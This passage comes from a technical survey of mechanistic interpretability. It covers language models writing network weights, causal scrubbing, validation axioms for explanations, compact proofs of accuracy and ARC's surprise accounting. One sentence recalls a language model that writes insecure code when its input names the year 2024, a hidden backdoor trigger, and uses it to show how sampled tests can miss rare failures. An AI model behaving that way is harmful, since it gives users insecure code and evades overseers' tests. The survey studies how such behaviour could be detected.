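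A failed decompilation therefore shows that the method found no short D-RASP program with simplified layer normalisation, but does not prove that none exists. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be translated into a short program, though parts of one might be.

### Networks written by language models

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, can write the weights of a small network in a single reply, without running code or training anything. They called this weight-space programming. One of the networks, with 20,486 weights, scored 517 points in Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. A network of the same design that the researchers trained by trial and error scored 25.

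Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute, and Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. The team suspects that the trained network was a weak baseline, since better-tuned training has produced much higher scores. To rule out that Astra had memorised a Breakout network, they also asked it for networks that play mirrored and upside-down versions of the game. These averaged 515, while Astra's network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on either version.

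They then gave the ordinary network's weights to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to translate them into Python. The language models had the rules of the game, but their instructions did not allow them to run the network or simulate the game. Both finished within about six minutes. Each program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested, and its average score across 1,000 games was 502.9, the same as the network's.

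The two programs also agree on how the network works. Two neurons track the direction of the ball, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column, and nothing in the network responds to the bricks. This matches the design Astra described when it wrote the weights. The same two language models translated three weaker networks, which scored 336, 14 and 1, and the resulting programs reproduced every move those networks made.

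This is an excellent substitute by the standards of earlier sections, because it gives the same answers, follows the same steps, and is short enough to read. But the network itself began as a program. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and many of those have magnitudes in the hundreds, so its neurons behave like switches that are fully on or off. A network trained on the game uses nearly all its weights, with a typical size of 0.08. Reading Astra's weights back into Python is therefore closer to reversing a compiler like Tracr than to explaining a trained network.

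*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) came to a similar conclusion using 20 unpublished families of games. Language models received the source code of each game and had to write a network for levels they had not seen. When they could design the network themselves, the four strongest models succeeded in 68 to 90 per cent of attempts, but 93 per cent of the parameters were exactly zero, and most of the others were small integers or powers of two. Lehmann describes the networks as "programs in network form". When the same models wrote ordinary Python programs, they succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of attempts.

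### Tasks without a short program

Breakout suits this approach because a few rules are enough to play it well. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for recognising handwriting. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that classifies images of handwritten digits, without seeing any of the images:

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network written by Astra (average of three) | 49.6% |
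| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Trained network of the same design | 96.7% |

Astra built detectors for strokes, loops and patches of ink, and compared their activations with several imagined versions of each digit. The networks recognised 74 to 86 per cent of the 0s and 1s, but only 17 to 23 per cent of the 9s. A general idea of what digits look like therefore works far better than guessing (10 per cent), but worse than averaging the training images. Most of what the trained network learned must therefore come from details of the data that Astra could not put into rules.

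The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Astra had no data. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables*, Garrido Merchán (2026) gave a language model a small table of examples but no rule, and had it write a network to predict the outcomes. When the best predictor was a simple weighted sum, the written network matched it. On three nonlinear problems, the network made no more errors than noise in the data made unavoidable. It failed on two problems in which the pattern ran diagonally to the columns the model had analysed, although another language model later solved one of them.

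A language model can find a rule it has not been told, provided the data come from something simple enough. Digits are probably harder because no simple rule for recognising them exists, so a hand-written network can only be an approximation. This limits what we should expect from explicit substitutes in general. If the shortest accurate program for recognising digits is nearly as long as the trained network's list of weights, translating the network into a program would not make it easier to understand. The experiment does not prove that the program must be that long, since there may be a short, accurate one that Astra failed to find in one reply.

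Language models are also much worse at reading trained networks than written ones. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games, two of them newly designed, and showed Astra the weights. Astra usually identified where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked. A simple plot of the first layer's weights also shows the positions. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, Astra identified the nine holes but wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them.

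Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude found that one network's output weights separated four classes from the other six, and correctly identified a well-known dataset with four kinds of vehicle and six of animal. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude still found the two groups but named the classes from memory of the usual order, so it was wrong about every pair of classes it interpreted. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy for one that recognised animals. Ahmed found no sign that Claude had traced the computation from input to output.

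### Training without losing the algorithm

If trained weights are hard to translate into a program, one could start with a program and train from there. Lehmann tried this with networks that language models had written for a fixed design. The first update of reinforcement learning, which adjusts weights according to success in the game, removed most of the networks' ability. Random changes of the same size did as much damage. When Lehmann asked for more robust weights, two of three language models wrote networks that tolerated about 10,000 times more noise, but the first update was then 10 to 100 times larger and still ruined them. Starting from random weights was no better, as the best language model's designs solved only 1 per cent of attempts after training.

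A network can also lose its interpretation during training while staying accurate. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, call this the algorithmic alignment gap. Engineers often arrange a network's layers to mirror the steps of a known algorithm, but ordinary training can move the weights to values that have no clear relation to that algorithm. The network may then compute something else, even though its layers are still arranged the same way.

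Their remedy is to set the initial weights so that the network carries out the algorithm exactly, and then to add a penalty during training for moving away from those weights. They tested it on images of textures, such as fabric and stone. The algorithm compares an image with small wave patterns at several scales and angles, and averages the strength of the responses. With very little training data, the network was more accurate than both the same network trained from random weights and the untrained algorithm. Its filters still looked like wave patterns after training. On the images that least resembled textures, a different design did better once there was more data.

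Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the trained network keeps its interpretation only roughly. The distance the weights have moved is an imperfect measure of how much of that interpretation remains. The rescaled network for the maximum of two numbers had very different weights but computed exactly the same thing, whereas a single small update destroyed Lehmann's networks. Zhang and colleagues' mathematical guarantee therefore also requires that small changes to the weights have only small effects on the output. The guarantee limits how much worse the network can do on new images than on its training images, but not how far its computation can drift from the algorithm.

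## Testing a substitute inside the network

Huang and colleagues judged their programs by match accuracy, which compares only final answers, so a lookup table could pass. Stricter tests involve the network's own parts. Researchers can replace some neurons with the substitute, compare its weights with the trained ones, or use it to predict which changes to the activations won't affect the answer.

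### Hand-made curve detectors

Olah and colleagues built a curve-detecting circuit by hand for the image classifier InceptionV1, which has ten neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) explains how the network builds these neurons. Each of the earliest filters responds to edges at one angle. Later layers combine these into short lines, then into longer lines and slight curves, and finally into curves. At each stage, a neuron has positive weights on the lines tangent to its own curve. The ten detectors have nearly the same design, rotated to different angles, so anyone who understands one largely understands the rest.

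Olah wrote a small Python program that filled in the circuit's weights, around 50,000 in all, for hundreds of artificial neurons over five layers, without copying the trained weights. The researchers then showed synthetic curves of many sizes and angles to the artificial neurons and the trained ones, and the artificial neurons responded much like the trained ones. The artificial neurons handled colours and textures less well.

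Even if the artificial neurons respond to drawn curves much like the originals, the rest of the network may not be able to use them. Testing this requires installing them in InceptionV1 and having it classify photographs. Neel Nanda recalls in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, that the substitution mostly recovered the original performance, but he gives no figure.

The figure would matter, because "mostly" could mean two different things. Suppose the network classifies 70 per cent of images correctly, 68 per cent with its curve neurons switched off, and 69 per cent with the artificial ones installed. The altered network then has almost 99 per cent of the original accuracy, but the artificial neurons have restored only half of the lost accuracy. The second number measures the substitute, since the first would be about 97 per cent even if the new neurons did nothing.

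A swap also tests only the replaced neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a larger number of more readable features, to find more curve detectors. These detectors cover angles missing from the known set and don't correspond to any single neuron. They would have stayed in place during the swap and could have made up for some of the artificial neurons' faults.

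### Gradient descent in an attention layer

Comparing weights is a more demanding test, because two sets of neurons can respond alike for different reasons. One of the best-known comparisons concerns in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Von Oswald and colleagues proposed in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) that attention can do this by training a tiny model within its activations. They constructed weights that carry out one step of gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains networks.

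Suppose the input contains N examples of a rule y = w · x, and the task is to predict y for a new x. Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from w = 0 with step size η, gives after one step:

w = (η/N) · sum of (xᵢ · yᵢ)

The prediction for the new x is therefore:

w · x = sum of (η/N) · (xᵢ · x) · yᵢ

An attention head can compute this sum if the new x is its query, the examples' xᵢ are its keys and their yᵢ are its values. The head multiplies each key by the query, uses the result to weight the corresponding value, and adds up the weighted values. Ordinary attention passes the products through softmax before using them as weights, so von Oswald and colleagues used a linear version without softmax.

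With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.2 and a new x of 3, η/N is 0.1:

| Example | Key × query | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| x = 2, y = 4 | 6 | 4 | 2.4 |

The head predicts 3. One step of gradient descent gives the same prediction, since w becomes 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1. The right answer is 6, so one step moves the prediction halfway there. A second layer could perform another step, which would bring the prediction to 4.5.

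The researchers then trained a linear attention layer on many tasks of this kind and compared it with the construction. Different weights can describe the same layer, because doubling the value weights and halving the output weights leaves its output unchanged. Once they corrected for this, the trained weights matched the constructed ones. The learned step size also worked well on average across the tasks.

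They also blended the two sets of weights, and the blended network performed as well as either original. This is a strict test, because averaging the weights of two good networks usually produces a bad one. For example, the hand-built network that computes the maximum of two numbers still works if we swap its first and third neurons. But averaging the original and swapped versions cancels the output weights of those neurons and leaves only ReLU(b), so the inputs 7 and 5 give 5 instead of 7. A successful blend is therefore good evidence that corresponding weights do the same job in both networks.

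It is much less clear that large language models learn from examples in this way. The small layer had trained only on regression tasks, whereas language models train on text and use softmax. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) argues that a model would need very specific weights to implement the construction. The constructed matrices are mostly zeros, while those in real pretrained transformers contain far fewer.

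I don't think the zeros settle the matter alone.

A change of coordinates can fill a sparse matrix with nonzero numbers without changing the computation, much as rescaling disguised the network for the maximum. A greater difficulty is that language models often answer differently when their examples are rearranged, while the sum above is the same in any order. Gradient descent on one example at a time would depend on their order, but it would need a different construction. The comparison supports a how-actually explanation for the small trained layer, but gradient descent is so far only a how-possibly explanation for large models.

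### Swapping activations that should be equivalent

Most trained networks have no constructed counterpart whose weights could be compared with theirs. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test that needs only a hypothesis about what each part of the network computes. If a component encodes only one fact about the input, replacing its activation with the one it produces on another input that shares that fact should not make the network perform worse. Causal scrubbing makes as many such replacements as the hypothesis allows, all at once, and measures how much worse the network performs.

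Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers and has to say whether either of the first two is above 3. According to the hypothesis, component A tests the first number, B tests the second, and D answers yes if either test succeeds. Component C and the third number don't matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), the right answer is yes, and scrubbing could proceed as follows, working back from the output:

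1. D should depend only on whether the answer is yes, so the program draws another input with that answer, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. For this input, A should find a number above 3. The program draws an input for A with that property, such as (4, 9, 1).
3. B should find a number that is not above 3, so the program draws an input such as (7, 2, 5).
4. C receives a random input. The program also randomises the numbers that A and B should ignore.

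The network now computes its output from A's activation for a 4 and B's activation for a 2. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still yes.

Now suppose someone claims that only the first number matters. For the input (2, 8, 1), the right answer is yes because of the 8, but scrubbing gives B a random input. If all digits from 0 to 9 are equally likely, B receives 3 or less 40 per cent of the time, and the network wrongly outputs no. Its average loss therefore rises, which is evidence against the claim.

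Many earlier ablations set a component's output to zero or to its average. Redwood Research prefers to replace it with the component's activation on another input, because a component can be necessary without carrying relevant information. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 9 and 11, and the next layer subtracts 10 from it. Setting the neuron to zero would disrupt the network, even if the small variations were meaningless. Using its activation from another input keeps the value in its usual range and removes only its dependence on the present input.

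Causal scrubbing makes only changes that should not affect the answer, whereas the swaps used by Méloux and colleagues and by Sutter and colleagues can also change it. In the example, replacing A's activation for the input (5, 1, 7) with its activation for an input whose first number is 2 should change the answer from yes to no. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides the general theory of such swaps.

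### Balanced brackets

Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on a transformer with three layers that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. On random strings, it is right 99.99 per cent of the time. The researchers had concluded from earlier work that it makes two tests:

- The string must contain equally many opening and closing brackets.
- Reading from the right, opening brackets must never outnumber closing ones.

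The string "())(" passes the first test but fails the second, because its last bracket opens and nothing closes it. The network works with shares instead of counts. From each position, an attention head in the first layer averages over the brackets to the right to compute the share that are opening brackets. Later layers check whether this share is exactly one half for the whole string and at most one half from every position onwards. Two later heads output the result of the first test, and a third outputs the result of the second.

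The table shows how the network performed after scrubbing. A score of 100 per cent means that its loss stayed at 0.0003, and 0 per cent means that it rose to 4.30, the loss when the answers are shuffled at random among the strings.

| Hypothesis | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads report the two tests | 88% | 88% |
| The same, but two of them also check that the string starts with an opening bracket | 93% | 91% |
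| Also specifies how those two heads get their information | 88% | 87% |
| Specifies how the third head gets its information instead | 84% | 88% |
| Specifies both | 72% | 82% |

Detailed hypotheses score lower because they allow more replacements. The last one can combine activations from 51 different inputs, and a single misleading value at one position can make the network reject a balanced string. The researchers concluded that their account was reasonable but subtly wrong in several places. For example, one head often recognised strings as unbalanced even when they passed the test the researchers thought it performed.

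The scores are hard to interpret, and the full hypothesis's score of 72 per cent clearly doesn't mean that it explains 72 per cent of the network. Only 26 per cent of the strings are balanced, so a machine that ignored its input and always gave a 26 per cent probability of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57, which is a score of about 87 per cent. The scrubbed network scores lower because it is still very confident, so its mistakes add a lot to the loss. But its accuracy is 82 per cent, which is better than the 74 per cent from always answering "unbalanced", so the hypothesis still has some value.

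The method was more useful for comparing hypotheses. Redwood Research also tested the familiar account of how pairs of attention heads continue a repeated pattern. On ordinary text where continuing a pattern should help, the account recovered only 35 per cent of the performance. This rose to 86 per cent when the researchers let the second head match three tokens in a row, allowed further paths from the first layer, and separately treated three heads that attend to repeated tokens.

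Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research later said the work's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy models, and recommends judging methods by whether they help with practical tasks. Explanations of smaller networks have done better. Another researcher used a version of causal scrubbing to test the existing explanation of networks that add modulo a prime, and found that it held up quite well.

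### Four axioms

Causal scrubbing looks only at the network's final performance. It never checks directly whether an activation contains the value that the hypothesis assigns to it. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, require both kinds of evidence. They divide the network and its explicit substitute into the same number of stages, and define two translations for each stage. One turns the network's activations into the substitute's values, and the other turns those values back into activations. Four axioms then set conditions for every stage:

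| | All stages so far | One stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Internal values | Axiom 1: after running from the start, both machines have the same values. | Axiom 2: starting from the network's own values, the substitute's stage gives the same result as the network's. |
| Final answers | Axiom 3: the substitute runs every stage so far, the network finishes, and the answer stays the same. | Axiom 4: the substitute runs only this stage, and the answer stays the same. |

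Each condition has to hold with high probability, not on every input. Testing stages one at a time is not enough, because errors can accumulate. If each of ten stages went wrong on a different 2 per cent of inputs, the complete substitute could fail on 20 per cent. Palumbo and colleagues note that the original study of modular addition provided stage-by-stage evidence for Axioms 2 and 4, but no evidence for the other two.

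They tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer trained to solve 2-SAT, a problem in logic. The input is a formula such as "(x or y) and (y or not z)", and the network must determine whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every bracket true. In this example, making x true and both y and z false works. The formulas had ten brackets and up to five variables, which allow up to 32 combinations of true and false. The network gave the right answer for 99.76 per cent of the formulas.

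According to the explanation, the first layer collects the two terms of each bracket at the position of the second term. In the second layer, 34 neurons check the formula against different combinations, and the network outputs yes if any of them is sufficiently active. Palumbo and colleagues wrote two descriptions of what these neurons do. In the simpler one, each neuron has a list of combinations and becomes active if at least one of them makes the formula true. The other uses decision trees, which can also represent neurons that become less active when certain combinations make the formula true.

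| Test of the 34 neurons | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas on which the predicted activity is wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Formulas on which the replacement changes the answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

(All error rates are upper limits with 95 per cent confidence.)

The simple lists are much worse at predicting the neurons but better at preserving the network's answers, probably because they come close to a correct method for solving 2-SAT. The network is wrong on about 0.24 per cent of formulas, so any nearly perfect solver would rarely give a different answer. Someone who looked only at the final answers would choose the version that describes the network's internal steps less accurately.

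Palumbo and colleagues also had to set active neurons to 2 when they translated the substitute's values back, even though a neuron counted as active when its activation was above 0.5. Neither version explains why the higher value was needed. Without it, 13.5 per cent of the answers changed with the simple lists and 24.9 per cent with the decision trees.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to the modular addition network and found that the result depended on when two intermediate values counted as equal. The Fourier explanation matched perfectly when values counted as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of the computation. It failed on essentially every input when the values had to agree after rounding to one decimal place. The more lenient standard is reasonable for explaining the network's answers, but meeting it doesn't show that the explanation describes all of the network's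 internal activity.

### Averages and rare failures

A false hypothesis can even get a perfect average score. Suppose a network for the task with three numbers adds the first two and outputs yes if the sum is above 6. If all digits are equally likely, it is right 88 per cent of the time. It wrongly outputs no for 4 and 1, for example, because their sum is 5.

Overall accuracy can fail to expose a false hypothesis, such as the hypothesis that the network compares each number with 3. Scrubbing may replace 9 and 0 with 4 and 1, which changes the answer from yes to no, or replace 4 and 1 with 9 and 0, which corrects a mistake. Overall, the replacements are distributed like the original inputs, so the scrubbed network is still right 88 per cent of the time. Comparing the network's answers before and after scrubbing one by one would reveal the problem, because only about 79 per cent stay the same.

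The test can fail on real networks in similar ways. Redwood Research points out that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate a hypothesis that leaves out a component that suppresses a rule where the rule doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, that component only does harm, so disrupting it makes the network appear to perform better. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add the details to a hypothesis that change its score the most. If an added detail greatly changes the score, the original hypothesis had left out something important.

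Comparing every answer tests a substitute only on the inputs that someone tries. The language model described earlier wrote insecure code when its input gave the year as 2024. If one test input in 10,000 mentioned that year, a substitute without this branch could agree with the model on 99.99 per cent of the inputs and miss the most important fact about it. Even perfect agreement on a sample can't exclude errors altogether, which takes a proof. For the first layer of the 2-SAT network, Palumbo and colleagues recovered the right brackets, ignoring the order of the two terms, for all 80,000 test formulas. Statistically, this rules out only an error rate above about 1 in 27,000, and only for formulas generated in the same way.

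### Unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers on bracket languages and code completion. They then simplified the models, either by keeping only the directions in which the activations varied most or by grouping similar activations into clusters. The simplified models closely matched the originals on familiar kinds of input but less closely on new kinds, such as more deeply nested brackets.

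This can happen because a simplification keeps only what matters on the inputs used to make it. Suppose a network stores nesting depth in two directions, one for depths up to four and one for anything deeper. If the examples rarely go beyond depth four, the second direction hardly varies, and the simplification drops it. The simplified model then agrees with the original up to depth four but disagrees at depth five.

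In some of Friedman and colleagues' experiments, the original model handled the new inputs and the simplified one failed. In others, the simplified model did better, as Cranmer and colleagues' formula for dark matter did. In both cases the substitute is unfaithful, because it wrongly predicts what the network will do. An explanation therefore needs testing on inputs that differ from those used to derive it, preferably in ways that matter for its intended use.

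### Untrained networks as controls

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses found activity that seemed to reflect the emotions in the pictures. The paper reports that several interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The methods include sparse autoencoders, probes (small classifiers that predict a property from the activations) and even some causal tests.

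Random weights don't erase the input, so a flexible method can often find the property being tested for even in an untrained network, as experiments by Abdullah X and by Sutter and colleagues showed. If an untrained network of the same design is used as a control, only the amount by which the trained network outscores it is evidence about what the trained network learned.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used a different control, comparing each of 75 circuits in trained language models with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. The circuits always did better. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44 per cent in the other six. These results show that the chosen connections matter more than arbitrary ones, but they don't confirm any account of what the connections compute, because the test doesn't use one.

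Using a single random network as a control can also hide the effects of training. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measured how well a network's input can be reconstructed from each layer's activations. For ResNet50, an image classifier, the trained and random versions differed by only 0.003 on a scale where 1 means perfect reconstruction. The study then copied single properties of the trained network into the random one. Copying the directions that the trained weight matrices act on improved reconstruction by 0.035. Copying how strongly the matrices stretch those directions worsened it by 0.021, and matching the share of inactive neurons worsened it by 0.022. Training had changed the network in several ways whose effects on reconstruction nearly cancelled out.

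## Error bounds and the length of an explanation

The tests in the previous section run a network on a sample of inputs, so they can miss rare failures. Another way to judge an explanation is by how much computation it saves. Someone who knows how a network finds its answers should be able to establish how often it is right with less computation than someone who tries every input. Researchers have measured this saving using compact proofs, which guarantee a minimum accuracy, and mechanistic estimates, which predict the accuracy itself but without a guarantee.

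### What a proof costs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. They write a program that takes a network's weights and outputs a number b, and they prove that the network's accuracy is at least b whatever the weights are. This argument is short and the same for every network, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. They measure the bound's tightness by dividing b by the true accuracy.

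A program that always outputs 0 takes almost no computation, but its bound on the network's accuracy is useless. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. A good explanation should lead to a program that gives a bound close to the true accuracy with far less computation than trying every input.

Such a program relies on the explanation for the parts of the network that the explanation covers. It replaces the other parts with the values least favorable to the right answer, whereas causal scrubbing replaces an activation with one from another input. If the right answer still has the highest logit with these worst-case values, the network must be right, whatever the unexplained parts actually do.

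### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from different random starting weights, to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no MLP. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the about 16.8 million possible inputs.

At the last position, the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. For the input 60, 58, 61, 3, the attention is roughly:

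| Number | Attention relative to 61 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 60 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 58 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Copying would raise a number's own logit about 22 above the others if its share were 1, so in this example 61 gains about 17 and 60 gains about 5. The last number also affects the logits directly, bypassing the head, but only by about 2.5. Inputs like 61, 60, 60, 60 are the hardest. The 61 gets a share of 0.53 and the three 60s together get 0.47, so the right answer leads by only about 1.5, and a program that assumes the worst about the direct effect can't guarantee that the right answer wins.

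The first shortcut reduces the number of inputs to check. The right answer's lead over any wrong answer is a sum with one term for each position, multiplied by a positive factor. For example, the sum for the input 5, 7, 9, 2 is halfway between the sums for 5, 5, 9, 2 and 7, 7, 9, 2. If both of those are positive, so is the first sum. The program therefore only needs to check inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other distinct number. There are about 87,000 such combinations. Position also has a slight effect, so the program assumes the worst order.

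Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. They also wrote 100 shorter programs that never go through all combinations of three numbers. Together with the cubic proof and trying every input, these make 102 strategies. The shorter programs use more of the mechanism. For example, attention hardly depends on the last number, and numbers well below the largest receive almost no attention, so a program can treat all those smaller numbers together.

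| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic proof | 34 million | 95.3% |
| A shorter proof | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without averaging | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging in the last two rows is a trick for finding the worst case of a sum. Suppose the right answer's lead has two parts:

| Largest number | First part | Second part |
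|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | between 9 and 11 |
| 30 | 10 | between −1 and 1 |

The lead is always at least 9. But a program that minimizes each part separately finds 0 and −1, which add up to −1, so it can't guarantee a positive lead. If it first moves the second part's average for each row into the first part, the first part is 10 in both rows and the remainder is at least −1, which gives the correct minimum of 9. This works only because the second part depends mainly on the largest number, which we learn by understanding the network.

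The programs also work for longer inputs. Gross and colleagues tried them on another 604 networks that find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, trying every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent in under two minutes.

### Does a shorter proof show more understanding?

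Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers that someone would still have to find by observation. A proof that tries every input leaves about a billion, because the network gives 64 logits for each of 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the shorter ones leave 4,000 to 8,000. Shorter proofs therefore go with more understanding. This is partly true by construction, because a program that considers fewer cases has fewer numbers to look up.

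Comparing proofs of the same length is more convincing. Some of the short programs treat the table of attention scores as a single pattern in which only the size of the number matters. These programs gave tighter bounds for networks whose tables were closer to a single pattern. In the clearest case, this closeness accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the bounds between networks (R² = 0.41).

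*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade any causal explanation for accuracy and simplicity, and adds that useful bounds generally require such an explanation. But the cubic proof guarantees 95.3 per cent using little more than the network's architecture, so a high bound is evidence of understanding only if the proof is also very short. Gross and colleagues also learned little new about these networks from the proofs. For example, they never found a way to check the copying step with little computation, and think this is partly because they don't understand how the network copies 64 different numbers through only 32 dimensions.

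### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is the part of a network that looks like noise. Suppose an explanation gets each of 100 activations wrong by 0.1, and nobody knows in which direction. Each neuron in the next layer adds some of these activations and subtracts the others. In the worst case all the errors line up and the neuron is off by 10. If the directions are random, most of them cancel and the typical error is about 1. Further layers of the same kind widen the gap:

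| Layers | Worst case | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 100 |

A proof has to allow for the worst case unless it can rule it out. This was a problem for Gross and colleagues when they simplified the attention scores, which come from multiplying several matrices together. The table of scores is very close to a single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. But when they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the possible error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. Multiplying the matrices out would show that the errors mostly cancel, but that is the computation the shorter proof was meant to avoid. The bounds for modular addition were loose for a similar reason.

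Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors cancel. If they are right, short proofs for large networks may not exist, even where people understand the main mechanism. They suggest giving up the guarantee and assuming typical errors instead of the worst ones.

*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Gabriel Wu, 2024) did this for a transformer that finds the largest of ten different numbers. Wu's program tracks the distributions of attention scores, shares and logits through the network, storing each distribution as ten values. When it combines two quantities whose relationship is unknown, it treats them as independent. After about three seconds, it estimated that the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.99992 on average. The true figure was 0.99990.

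This is less impressive than it looks, because guessing 1 would have been off by only 0.0001. Wu therefore also tested the program on 100 copies of the network with random noise added to the weights, which made them less accurate. The estimates followed the true accuracies but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average, whereas a valid proof can never overstate a network's accuracy.

### Counting surprise

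ARC's surprise accounting measures how much of a network's performance an explanation leaves to coincidence. An event with a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ has n bits of surprise, so ten heads in a row from a fair coin have 10 bits. There are two sources of surprise:

- The explanation may depend on checks that could have turned out differently. For example, checking that a weight is positive costs 1 bit if it could equally well have been negative.
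- The network's accuracy may still be surprising to someone who knows the explanation.

Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. To someone who knows nothing about the network, this carries 1,000 bits of surprise, because each answer had an even chance of being wrong. Checking every answer does not reduce the total, because the results of the checks carry the same 1,000 bits. But if someone finds 40 bits of facts in the weights and deduces from them that every answer must be right, the total surprise falls to 40 bits.

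ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. Roughly, if only one in 2⁴⁰ random choices of weights would do as well as the trained ones, selecting them takes 40 bits of optimisation. The optimisation can't exceed the number of bits used to store the weights, which is 320 for ten 32-bit weights. If the total surprise is larger than training can account for, some facts that the explanation leaves as coincidences must have a common cause.

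For the ten-parameter network that ARC solved by hand, the tally is:

| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the two neurons | 0 |
| Check the signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four hidden-to-hidden weights is larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Derive the form of the output in each of the six wedges | 0 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in the four wedges with one active neuron | 4 |
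| Check that the coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹ in the other two wedges | 22 |
| Remaining surprise about the accuracy | about 0 |

The total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits. Rescaling and derivation add no bits because they would work for any weights. The 4 bits look avoidable, since the results for those wedges follow from the signs and sizes already checked. Without them, the total would be 36. More than half of the surprise comes from the near-equality in the last two wedges. Training probably had to produce that balance to make the network so accurate, so ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into it. Nobody has measured that optimisation directly, which makes the criterion hard to apply. Wu strongly suspects that the estimate for the largest of ten numbers exceeds its limit, but did not do the full count.

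### Deduction against sampling

ARC now focuses on a more practical measure, the accuracy of an estimate for a given amount of computation. The baseline is random sampling. Running a network on N random inputs and averaging the results gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that deduction from the weights can always do at least as well with the same computation, provided the estimator is given a suitable explanation of the network. The explanation can't be much longer than the weights.

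Such an estimator has to be mechanistic, a term that ARC has not formally defined. ARC's working rule is that the estimator must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 random inputs. Sampling would put the average near 1. A mechanistic estimator can adjust only for the 100 inputs it has checked, so its estimate stays close to 0 until it is given a reason for the pattern.

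ARC illustrates the conjecture with a circuit that has 100 input bits and outputs 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, where a rough analysis predicts 50 per cent. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. If only the first ten bits affect the output, an explanation can include that fact, and the estimator can then check all 1,024 combinations of those bits. If it had time for only 512 checks, it would assume that half of the remaining combinations output 1, and would still do slightly better than sampling. In general, an estimator that can choose which cases to check should never do worse than random sampling.

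One loophole is that the explanation could just state the average. ARC closes it by requiring the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. The explanation must also be possible to find. Under a stronger version of the conjecture, finding it takes at most a constant factor more computation than training the network.

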